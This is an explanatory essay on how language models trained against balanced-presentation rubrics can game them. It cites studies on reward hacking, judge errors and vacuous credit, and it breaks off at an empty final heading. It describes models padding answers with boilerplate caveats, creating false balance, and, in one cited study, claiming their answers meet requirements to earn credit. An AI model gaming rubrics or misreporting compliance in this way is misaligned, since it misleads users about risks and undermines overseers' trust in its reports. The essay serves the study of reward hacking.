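# False balance and boilerplate caveats as ways of gaming balanced-presentation rubrics

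## What a balanced-presentation rubric asks for

A balanced-presentation rubric is a checklist for scoring an AI model's answers. It gives credit for stating both the favourable and the unfavourable facts about a subject, such as a medicine's benefits and harms or an investment's possible gains and losses. It is meant to keep the model from learning during training to slant facts to please the people who rate its answers.

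A model trained against a checklist may learn to satisfy only its wording. An answer can name a benefit and a risk and recommend a doctor without helping the reader decide. Gaming a rubric means raising the score without serving the rubric's purpose. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

### How ratings train a model

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model can produce many different answers to the same question. Developers then use ratings to make some of those answers more likely than others. In the common form of the procedure, people read two answers to one question and mark the better one; in a cheaper form, another model does the marking. Developers fit a separate "reward model" to these choices, which assigns a number to any answer. The usual formula sets the chance that a rater prefers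 answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give even odds. If raters choose A in 55 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap between the rewards is about 0.2.

Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. One such training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, draws several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of their rewards.

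The division can turn a slight but consistent preference among raters into a strong influence on training. If half the answers in a group score 0.2 higher than the other half, and nothing else separates them, the division puts the first half one unit above the average and the second half one unit below, just as it would if the gap were 2. In practice, the answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect, and developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

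### One fact in two frames

The wording of a true statement can produce this kind of preference. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some saw the outcomes as chances of living and others as chances of dying. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures each group read, expressed per 100 patients.

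| | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival frame | 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five |
| Mortality frame | 10 die during the operation or recovery, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five | None die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year, 78 by the end of five |

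The rows carry the same information, since subtracting either one from 100 gives the other. Yet the share who favoured radiation rose from 18% in the survival frame to 44% in the mortality frame. Tversky and Kahneman explain that removing a 10% risk of immediate death seems a bigger benefit than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The words "live" and "die" were not the only influence, as McNeil and colleagues found that surgery also became more popular when the data were given as life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities.

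Suppose a user asks an AI model how dangerous the operation is. The model could answer that 90 of 100 patients survive it, or that 10 of 100 die. If raters slightly prefer the first answer, training teaches the model to give it, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

Applying the lung-cancer study to AI training is an inference, because the participants chose treatments and did not grade answers. The study shows that people respond differently to equivalent statements, and a procedure that learns from people's responses can pick up that difference. It does not show which framing raters would favor, and a rater who values caution might well prefer the mortality figure.

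### The proposed remedy

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, used in place of a single overall verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each question has its own weighted criteria. A judge, here a language model, decides yes or no whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward used in training is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A balanced-presentation rubric includes at least one criterion for favourable information and at least one for adverse information.

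Mahmoud and colleagues note that rubrics offer supervision that people can read and control more easily than an overall rating. A developer can see which criterion an answer failed and change that criterion. A balanced-presentation rubric also withholds credit from an answer that leaves out bad news, however pleasant the answer is to read, whereas an overall rating may not penalize the omission and may even reward it.

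Framing research provides another argument for giving both figures. Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational chooser's preference should not depend on how the options are described, a principle they call invariance. People would satisfy it if they converted every description into one standard form before choosing, but the evidence suggests they don't do this unprompted. An answer that gives both figures does the conversion for them. The framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients, so hiring better-qualified raters would probably not remove the bias.

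An alternative is to use one frame, such as survival, for all answers. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would make the same choice in both versions of the medical problem if they coded the outcomes in one frame. But someone still has to pick the frame, and whichever they pick favours one of the treatments. Asking for both sides avoids this problem.

In most questions, however, the adverse information is a separate fact. Readers told that 90 of 100 patients survive can work out that 10 die, but they cannot work out that a medicine causes bleeding from the fact that it prevents heart attacks. A balance requirement is most useful in these cases, but its wording also has to specify more, because someone must decide which adverse facts count and how much each one matters.

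Rubric designers tend to list things that should appear in an answer. "Names a risk" is a presence-based criterion, which an answer meets by including something, while "Makes no misleading claim about safety" is an absence-based criterion, which an answer meets by avoiding something. When Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts, presence-based items held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the fact that a designer can write down the facts and disclaimers that belong in an answer, but can hardly write down every way an answer might mislead. The items came from general rubric collections, not from rubrics about balance. But a rubric that asks for a favourable item and an adverse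 item would lean the same way, because an answer meets both criteria by including something.

### Older rules on balance

Regulators have required balanced presentation since long before language models existed. In the United States, a section of Title 21 of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, published in 1975 and amended several times since, sets the terms for prescription-drug advertisements. An advertisement fails if it lacks "a fair balance between information relating to side effects and contraindications" and information on effectiveness. (Contraindications are conditions that rule out use of the drug.) A proviso protects any advertisement whose true information about side effects is "comparable in depth and detail with the claims for effectiveness or safety".

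Depth and detail are properties of the text, and the proviso does not rank side effects by what they would mean for a patient. A long passage on nausea may therefore match a long passage on prevented strokes in both respects. A neighbouring clause forbids omitting material facts about the consequences of using the drug, so the advertiser cannot leave out the worst risk, but how much weight that risk should get beside the others remains open.

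The drafters evidently expected evasion, because the same section lists specific faults. An advertisement may not use a general term such as "blood dyscrasias" in place of the specific blood disorders, unless the approved labelling already does so. It may lack fair balance if it does not present side effects with a "prominence and readability reasonably comparable" to the claims, taking into account factors such as typography, layout, contrast and white space. It may also lack fair balance if it promotes a drug to a particular class of patients, such as the elderly, without adequate emphasis on the side effects that especially concern them. An amendment in force since May 2024 requires television and radio advertisements aimed at consumers to present the major risks in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner", in readily understandable language and without sounds or images likely to interfere.

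Much of this disappears when people shorten the rule. *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024*, a set of slides from the US drug regulator, the FDA, reduces fair balance to "a balanced risk and efficacy presentation". A rubric criterion is usually about that long. Advertisers have not reliably followed even the full rule. *Comments on FDA Enforcement of Drug Advertising Regulations*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, cites a 1992 study that found no fair balance in 40% of the journal advertisements it reviewed.

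The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, requires in Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, that communications "must be fair and balanced" and give "balanced treatment of risks and potential benefits". The rule allows information in a footnote only where the placement "would not inhibit an investor's understanding", and it requires firms to provide explanations suited to the audience. It does not specify which risks a firm must mention, so a warning that all investments can lose value could arguably count as a treatment of risk. FINRA partly addresses this in its guidance, *Communication with Public*, by asking whether firms balance specific claims of benefit with "the key risks specific to that product or service".

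The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). According to the law firm GRSM's *SEC Risk Alert on Advisers Act Marketing Rule Compliance*, an adviser may not discuss potential benefits without "fair and balanced treatment of any associated material risks or limitations". This duty applies only when the adviser mentions a benefit, and it covers only material risks. Both limits are sensible, but someone must still judge which risks are material and what treatment is fair.

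The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a set of quality criteria for leaflets and online tools that help patients choose between treatments, also include balance. In an advertisement, balance is between the merits and risks of the one product being promoted, whereas a decision aid compares options, often including doing nothing. Comparing options raises the harder question of whether two options deserve equal treatment when the evidence favours one. Users ask AI models both about the merits and risks of a single product and about how options compare.

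Words such as "fair", "reasonably" and "material" work well enough when an official reads the whole document and decides whether it misleads. But a rubric designer has to turn them into yes-or-no items that a judge can apply thousands of times. Any part of fairness the items omit doesn't affect the reward.

### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A user who once had a stomach ulcer asks an AI model whether to take a certain medicine. Five-year trials have followed people who take the medicine and people who don't.

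| Per 1,000 people over five years | Without the medicine | With the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 40 | 30 |
| Serious bleeds | 10 | 18 |

On average, then, the medicine prevents 10 heart attacks and causes 8 serious bleeds per 1,000 people. The framing problem arises again, because an answer could truthfully report that the medicine cuts heart attacks by a quarter, that it raises serious bleeds by 80%, or that 982 of 1,000 people who take it have no serious bleed.

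The averages also do not describe this user, because a past ulcer makes a bleed more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles the risk both with and without the medicine. Among 1,000 such people, the medicine would then raise the number of serious bleeds from 20 to 36. That is 16 extra bleeds for the 10 heart attacks it prevents, so the ulcer may well be the most important fact in the answer.

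The rubric for this question has five criteria of equal weight. The answer

1. names a benefit of the medicine;
2. names a risk of the medicine;
3. states a limitation;
4. advises the user to see a professional;
5. says that the past ulcer raises this user's risk of bleeding.

All five criteria check whether something is present in the response. The first four would suit a question about almost any medicine, and only the fifth requires the model to use what the user said. No criterion requires numbers or a comparison of the benefit with the harm. The rubric is still plausible, and probably better than many because it includes the fifth criterion.

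An answer can meet wording like this with boilerplate caveats, which would fit many other answers unchanged and so give the user no information about this medicine. "Results vary from person to person" states a limitation, and "talk to your doctor before starting any medicine" gives the advice that the fourth criterion requires. Even a strict judge would have to accept both. A lenient judge might also accept "all medicines can have side effects" as naming a risk.

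The answer may instead create false balance by giving real information the wrong relative weight. It might report that the medicine protects the heart, that it can cause bleeding and that an ulcer adds to the bleeding risk, and then conclude that the two sides roughly cancel out and the choice is a matter of taste. If the ulcer does double the risk, the counts are 16 against 10, so the answer makes the two sides look more equal than they are. The counts alone would not settle the decision, because a heart attack and a bleed may differ in severity, but a user who sees only "a benefit and a risk" cannot weigh one against the other.

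The decisive fact may also be in the text where the user does not notice it. For example, a long answer might mention, in the middle of a paragraph on dosage and storage, that bleeding risk is elevated in cases of prior peptic ulceration. The judge finds this buried risk because the fifth criterion requires looking for it. The user has no list of criteria and may not recognise "prior peptic ulceration" as the stomach ulcer mentioned in the question.

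## How training can raise the rubric score and worsen the answer

### What counts as gaming

Evaluators can detect gaming by asking a model the same questions before and after a period of training and comparing two quantities. S is the average rubric score of the answers. U is how well the answers serve the rubric's purpose, which for a balance rubric is to inform the reader about both sides. Gaming occurs when S rises while U stays level or falls. If both rise, any part of the increase in S that comes from text of no use to the reader is still gaming.

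Researchers mostly call this "reward hacking", but they define it differently. *RubricArmor* (2026), a proposal for repairing rubrics before training, uses a 2022 definition that requires the true objective to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) restricts the term to a model that learns to cater to its training judge's preferences. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "rubric exploitation" for answers that score well but violate the spirit of the rubric.

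For balance rubrics, the definition should include cases where U stays the same rather than falling, as when a boilerplate caveat earns credit. It should also include cases where the judge makes no mistake.

Unlike gaming the rubric, failing for lack of knowledge does not raise the score. A model that never learned the link between stomach ulcers and bleeding will leave the ulcer out of its answer and rightly lose credit for it.

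Gaming a rubric requires no aim, whereas deception involves aiming, roughly, to make someone believe something false. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only the user's question during training, not the rubric. An answer that games a rubric may also contain only true sentences.

A judge's mistakes lead to gaming when they follow a pattern. If the judge repeatedly gives undeserved credit to a certain kind of wording, training makes that wording more common. If the mistakes were random, training would average most of them out.

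Nobody can observe U directly, so researchers use stand-ins, such as a stronger judge, a judge who doesn't see the rubric, or a set of criteria kept out of training. Each has faults, and much of the dispute over the evidence is about those faults.

### How the criteria add up

The usual reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns. With K criteria of positive weights w₁ to w_K, and s = 1 for each criterion the answer meets and s = 0 for each it misses, that share is the normalised weighted sum

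R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

which runs from 0 to 1. This is additive scoring, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging of this kind as the default. Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, an answer earns the weight of a fault by not having it, so the reward still runs from 0 to 1.

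The user with the past ulcer could get either of two answers. One is a ritual answer: "This medicine can help prevent heart attacks. It can also cause bleeding. Results vary from person to person, so talk to your doctor before starting it." The other is short and specific: "Per 1,000 people over five years, this medicine prevents about 10 heart attacks and causes about 8 serious bleeds. Among people who have had an ulcer, as you have, it causes closer to 16."

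| Criterion (equal weights) | Ritual answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names a benefit | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Names a risk | 1 | 1 |
| 3. States a limitation | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Advises seeing a professional | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Says the ulcer raises this user's risk | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The ritual answer wins even though the judge has made no error. If these two answers formed a group in Group Relative Policy Optimization, their mean score would be 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ritual answer would get an adjusted score of +1 and the specific answer −1, so training would make the ritual answer more likely and the specific one less likely.

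A developer could respond by giving the fifth criterion more weight. If its weight is w and the others keep a weight of 1, the ritual answer scores 4/(4 + w) and the specific answer scores (2 + w)/(4 + w), so the specific answer wins when w is above 2. To guarantee that every answer with the ulcer warning outscores every answer without it, w would have to exceed 4, the combined weight of the other criteria. In a rubric with thirty criteria of otherwise equal weight, it would have to exceed 29.

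The specific answer could also score 1.0 by adding the two missing sentences. The highest-scoring answer to this rubric therefore contains the ulcer warning, and advice to see a doctor is reasonable for this user anyway. If training always found the highest-scoring answer, this rubric would cause some padding at worst. But training starts from what the model already writes and reinforces the better-scoring part of that, rather than searching all possible answers.

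### Why training favours the cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains this in terms of expected reward. Under additive scoring, the expected reward is the weighted average of the model's probabilities of meeting each criterion, so a ten-percentage-point increase on one criterion adds as much as the same increase on any other criterion of equal weight. But some of these probabilities are much harder to raise than others. A model needs almost no further training to remind a patient to drink water, whereas deciding correctly how urgently the patient needs care takes clinical reasoning that the model may not have.

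A criterion can affect training only when sampled answers in the same group differ on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially advises seeing a doctor in half its answers and mentions the ulcer in one out of twenty. With eight answers per question, about 99% of groups will contain some answers that advise seeing a doctor and some that don't, but only about 34% will contain any that mention the ulcer. Training therefore has far more opportunities to reinforce the advice than to reinforce mentioning the ulcer.

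This need not last, because once every answer in a group advises seeing a doctor, that criterion no longer separates them and the harder criteria matter more. With only five criteria, a model soon runs out of easy ones. But rubrics in the medical collections typically have around thirty, so a model can keep gaining for a long time by adding one more easy item, making the answer longer each time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues from the training objective and does not claim to prove where the algorithm ends up.

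Criteria with equal weights may not have equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that the gap between a judge's scores for meeting a criterion and missing it can differ across criteria, even when the judge correctly tells which were met. This matters when judges give graded scores, and strict yes-or-no scoring removes the difference.

Another objection is that the sum ignores how criteria depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes this as treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. In the ulcer case, advice to discuss the bleeding risk with a doctor is worth more if the user has learned that their own risk is unusually high, but the sum gives it the same credit either way.

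### Credit for content that is missing

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, graded the answers against the same rubrics.

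Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had marked unmet at the last check but now marked met. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

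By the end of the weak-judge medical run, nearly two-thirds of what the model appeared to be newly learning was, in the panel's view, missing from its answers. The percentages cover only new credits, not everything the judge credited. They are conservative, because a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member rejected it. When the researchers repeated the run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

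The model still improved overall. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 of the weak-judge run, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Judge error erased about a fifth of that gain, at least as measured by HealthBench, which itself uses rubrics. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of fault. The most common fault, at 32.9%, was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one half, even though the grading instructions explicitly required every part to be met. Another 21.1% came from matching the general topic instead of the specific claim, and 17.9% from inferring a claim that the answer never stated. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of faults was almost the same.

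Two-part criteria are a problem for balance rubrics because balance itself has two parts. If a criterion reads "States the main benefit and the main risk", a judge may wrongly accept an answer that gives only the benefit. Splitting it into two criteria should reduce this error, but under additive scoring a one-sided answer then gets half the credit and can make up the other half on other criteria.

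Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, because schedules vary. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. The paper calls this "vacuous credit" and reports that judges give it to empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications.

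Fan and Yoon tested whether model judges give credit to answers that lack the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a particular criterion and had another model delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the editing model instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The judges therefore did respond to the missing content, but they usually gave credit without it. If the editing model left traces of that content, these results make the judges look worse than they are.

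A model can also learn to claim that its answers comply with the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions, first to imitate answers that another model had written to satisfy the rubrics, and then on rubric scores. It increasingly stated that its answers were correct or met the requirements, and by step 600 a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the researchers told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for mere claims of compliance, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model that was initially prepared in a different way used such phrases in only 1.7% of its answers, so the habit depended on more than the judge.

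All of these results rely on language models to catch other language models' mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical experts using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the panel is far from perfect. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored only slightly lower than the others at 76.3. However, this test used answers from older GPT-4 models and none from the models in training. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary answers could easily miss how its errors build up once training selects for them.

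### Credit that the rubric allows

Better judges reduce these errors but do not fix faults in the rubric. For the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare answers from the trained and untrained models, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Excluding ties, the panel picked the same winner with and without the rubric in only 27.8% of cases.

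The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues relate this pattern to an imbalance in what rubrics check. Presence-based criteria, which reward including something, held 90.2% of the weight, so the model could gain most by including more. The share of these criteria that its answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

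Disclaimer criteria, such as "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider", improved most, with the share that the answers met rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. These criteria held 8.4% of the weight, so the rise added about 2.9 points to the score, more than a fifth of the total gain of 13.5. The panel's safety rating, whose top mark called for "appropriate caveats" and no harmful guidance, fell slightly over the same period. Wrong claims elsewhere in the longer answers may have offset some benefit from the disclaimers, but there is no sign in the ratings that the extra disclaimers made the answers safer overall.

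The reversal may be smaller than the panel's ratings suggest. The panel was told to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with those instructions would tend to dislike a model whose answers had nearly tripled in length. The scale for factual correctness also measured the number of errors, not their rate. Across checkpoints, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The trained model may therefore have been no less accurate per claim, though the larger number of false statements would still be a real problem for readers.

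Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link to presence-based criteria is a correlation. They did not train a model on a rubric with a different mix of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. They found a smaller decline in the overall rating, from 4.64 to 4.41, when they tested the same trained model on HealthBench questions, and they consider this consistent with HealthBench's more even mix of criteria. But the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges did not see those rubrics, so the smaller decline more likely reflects the questions themselves.

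A rubric may also reward a bad habit directly. *Rubricon* (2026) discusses an emergency-care question for which a language model wrote the rubric. Some of the criteria rewarded "hedging over clarity", and at one stage the rubric ranked two models' answers in the opposite order from a physician-written rubric. The correlation between the two rubrics' scores rose from 0.420 to 0.925 after those criteria were removed, along with some that every answer met. This is one example with eight answers, but a balance rubric could easily have similar faults, because hedged wording looks like fairness.

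### Higher coverage and lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* evaluates answers using criteria held out from training rather than an overall verdict. The researchers used additive scoring to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. They then tested it on two kinds of criteria from HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on to assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. One of them requires that an emergency referral be clear and not lost in other text.

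Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge scored both, so the gap cannot be due to one judge being stricter than another. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs, and it also fell in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the smaller model and tested it during training, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

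DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model used as the judge, scored 0.62 for agreement with individual physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Scores from other judges also fell after training, but by different amounts. The loss was only 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge, while with GPT-5.6-luna the score fell from 33.7 for the untrained model to 14.4 for the trained one. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%.

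The untrained model gave short, cautious medical answers that failed most of the detailed criteria but contained less to object to. To test whether length alone explained the fall, the researchers halved the response limit during training. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. They conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. But models trained with other scoring methods wrote answers of around 10,000 characters and scored about ten points higher, so length clearly doesn't fully explain the fall.

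Selecting good answers with these rubrics was not harmful in itself. The researchers also trained a model only to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage also improved. The faults may not have appeared because picking the best of six existing answers gives a model little chance to exploit a rubric's flaws, compared with hundreds of rounds of writing, scoring and adjusting.

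### A test that needs no training

If additive scoring rewards the wrong things, that should be visible in the reward before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changes. The changes below are in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
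| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The paraphrase shows how much the reward moves when nothing of substance changes. Deleting the answer's most important advice moved it no more than that. If the two effects simply add, an answer that lost its key recommendation but gained the name of a relevant condition or drug would score about 6 points higher. Recommending a needless and risky test did not lower the score, because no criterion prohibited it.

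Each criterion in a rubric of thirty equal criteria is worth about 3.3 points. Naming an item therefore raised the score roughly as much as meeting two criteria, while deleting the key advice usually lowered it by less than the value of one. The difference would be smaller in the ulcer rubric, where the warning has its own criterion with a fifth of the weight. A decisive fact is most at risk of being dropped when it is one item on a long list, or when the designer did not think to list it.

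These edits show what raises the reward but don't establish what a model will learn. Still, the trained models changed in the predicted direction. They wrote longer answers with more named items and did worse on the main decision.

### Missing penalties or additive scoring

According to Mahmoud and colleagues, a model pads its answers and makes more false claims because few rubric criteria penalise either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges their result but attributes the decline to adding up scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision. Designers should write more penalties if the first explanation is right, but could keep the existing criteria if the second is.

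The best evidence against additive scoring comes from experiments that left the wording of every criterion unchanged. Appropriateness was 34.9 instead of 26.0 when a group of criteria earned credit only if all of them were met, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark. These changes recovered about 32% and 38% of the 28.1 points lost in additive training. Both also helped in dialogue, but in science neither recovered more than 3.2 points, and rewriting the criteria one by one did no better. The only clear improvement in science, 7.5 points, came from grouping the criteria and rewriting each group as a single description.

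Appropriateness stayed at 25.3 even after the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate items, and added a small penalty for needless tests. This fits the arithmetic of the ulcer rubric, where one criterion can outrank all the others only if it weighs more than they do combined, and tripling its weight is not nearly enough in a list of thirty.

The same experiments also provide good evidence that missing penalties are part of the problem. The researchers added one criterion to each rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With additive scoring otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with regrouping, and coverage did not fall. The comparison favors the added criterion because it asks for nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria and carried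 between a sixth and a third of the total weight, far more than any ordinary item. Still, the result shows that additive scoring can produce better answers if the rubric includes a criterion with enough weight for what it had left out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria and adding clauses that cancel a group's credit for specified failures. Combining this full method with this criterion brought appropriateness to 43.1, which was better than either change alone but still 11 points below the untrained model. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. They also overlap, since a penalty too heavy to offset works much like a requirement.

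Judge error probably accounts for some of the remainder. After additive training, a judge from the training judge's family passed answers on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from about a quarter before. Judge error may also help explain why deleting key advice lowers the score only slightly, since Fan and Yoon found that judges often still give credit for deleted content. Regrouping criteria changes what the judge reads, so part of its benefit could come from fewer judging errors rather than different incentives. None of the experiments separates these effects.

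### From medical rubrics to balance rubrics

Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* focuses on balance. Their medical rubrics reward correct facts, useful advice and clear style, and include presenting both sides only where a question calls for it. No human readers took part in either set of experiments, so the results show how other models rated the answers, not what anyone learned from them.

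The models were also small. Larger ones may more easily recognise that an ulcer matters, which would bring the hard criteria closer in difficulty to the easy ones. Within the range tested, however, larger models did no better. The share of wrongly credited criteria grew at about the same rate in models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and appropriateness fell slightly more at 8 billion than at 4 billion. The most capable current models are well outside that range.

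How far the findings apply to balance rubrics depends largely on the kind of criteria those rubrics contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some indication of this by comparing four fields. On a shared set of appropriateness criteria, additive training lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item without discussing it gained 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, with no detectable gain in writing or science. Criteria in science often require a derivation, which a model can't supply by mentioning a term.

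A criterion such as "names a risk" is much closer to the medical kind. An answer can meet it with a word or two, so a balance rubric of such criteria would probably be easy to game. But demanding criteria may not be enough on their own. In science, merely naming something earned no credit, yet appropriateness still fell as the models lengthened their answers with real but unnecessary material. The comparison covers only four fields, whose rubrics differ in length and style as well as subject, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from the wording of the criteria. The researchers also have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

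## Why raters favour answers that mention a drawback

Developers check whether a balance rubric has improved a model's answers by asking human or model raters which answers they prefer. This check can mislead if raters reward signs of balance, such as a token drawback or the phrase "there are arguments on both sides", as well as balance itself.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it includes points against its own position. A two-sided message is refutational if it also includes a rebuttal of those points, and non-refutational if it doesn't. In the ulcer example, "it can cause bleeding" is non-refutational. Adding "but on average it prevents more heart attacks than it causes bleeds" would make it refutational.

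O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, pooled experiments that compared two-sided with one-sided messages. On average, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, and those that mentioned the arguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive. In advertising, however, leaving an objection unanswered did not make the message less persuasive, and it made the message more believable, probably because people expect advertisers to hide faults and so take an admission as a sign of honesty.

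In *Two-Sided Advertising*, Eisend (2006) pooled experiments on advertising alone and also found that admitting a fault made the source more credible. The tactic's effect depended on how much negative information the advertisement gave, how much that information mattered to buyers, and whether the admission seemed voluntary.

An advertiser therefore has a reason to admit a fault that buyers hardly care about, since this may gain their trust without losing many sales. An AI answer could gain trust in the same way. Saying that the medicine may cause mild nausea would meet the criterion "names a risk" and might make the answer seem candid, even if the answer never mentioned bleeding.

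Bayes' rule shows when readers are right to trust an admission. Suppose a reader thinks a share h of sources are candid, that candid sources admit a fault in a share c of their messages, and that slanted sources do so in a share d. After reading an admission, the reader should put the chance that the source is candid at

hc / (hc + (1 − h)d).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all sources are fair, and that fair sources admit a fault 80% of the time while slanted ones do so 20% of the time. An admission then raises the chance that a source is fair from 50% to 80%. But if slanted sources learn to admit faults as often as fair ones, the chance stays at 50%. A rubric that rewards naming a drawback has this effect because it makes the admission routine, whether or not the rest of the answer is fair. Raters who still treat the admission as a sign of candour will then trust the answer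 too much.

The effect may be weaker for AI answers than for advertisements. A user who doesn't think the model is selling anything has less reason to be surprised when an answer mentions a drawback, and O'Keefe's results for non-advertising messages give little reason to expect an unanswered objection to help. The advertising research therefore makes the concern plausible, but settling it requires evidence on AI answers.

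### Reward models and vague answers

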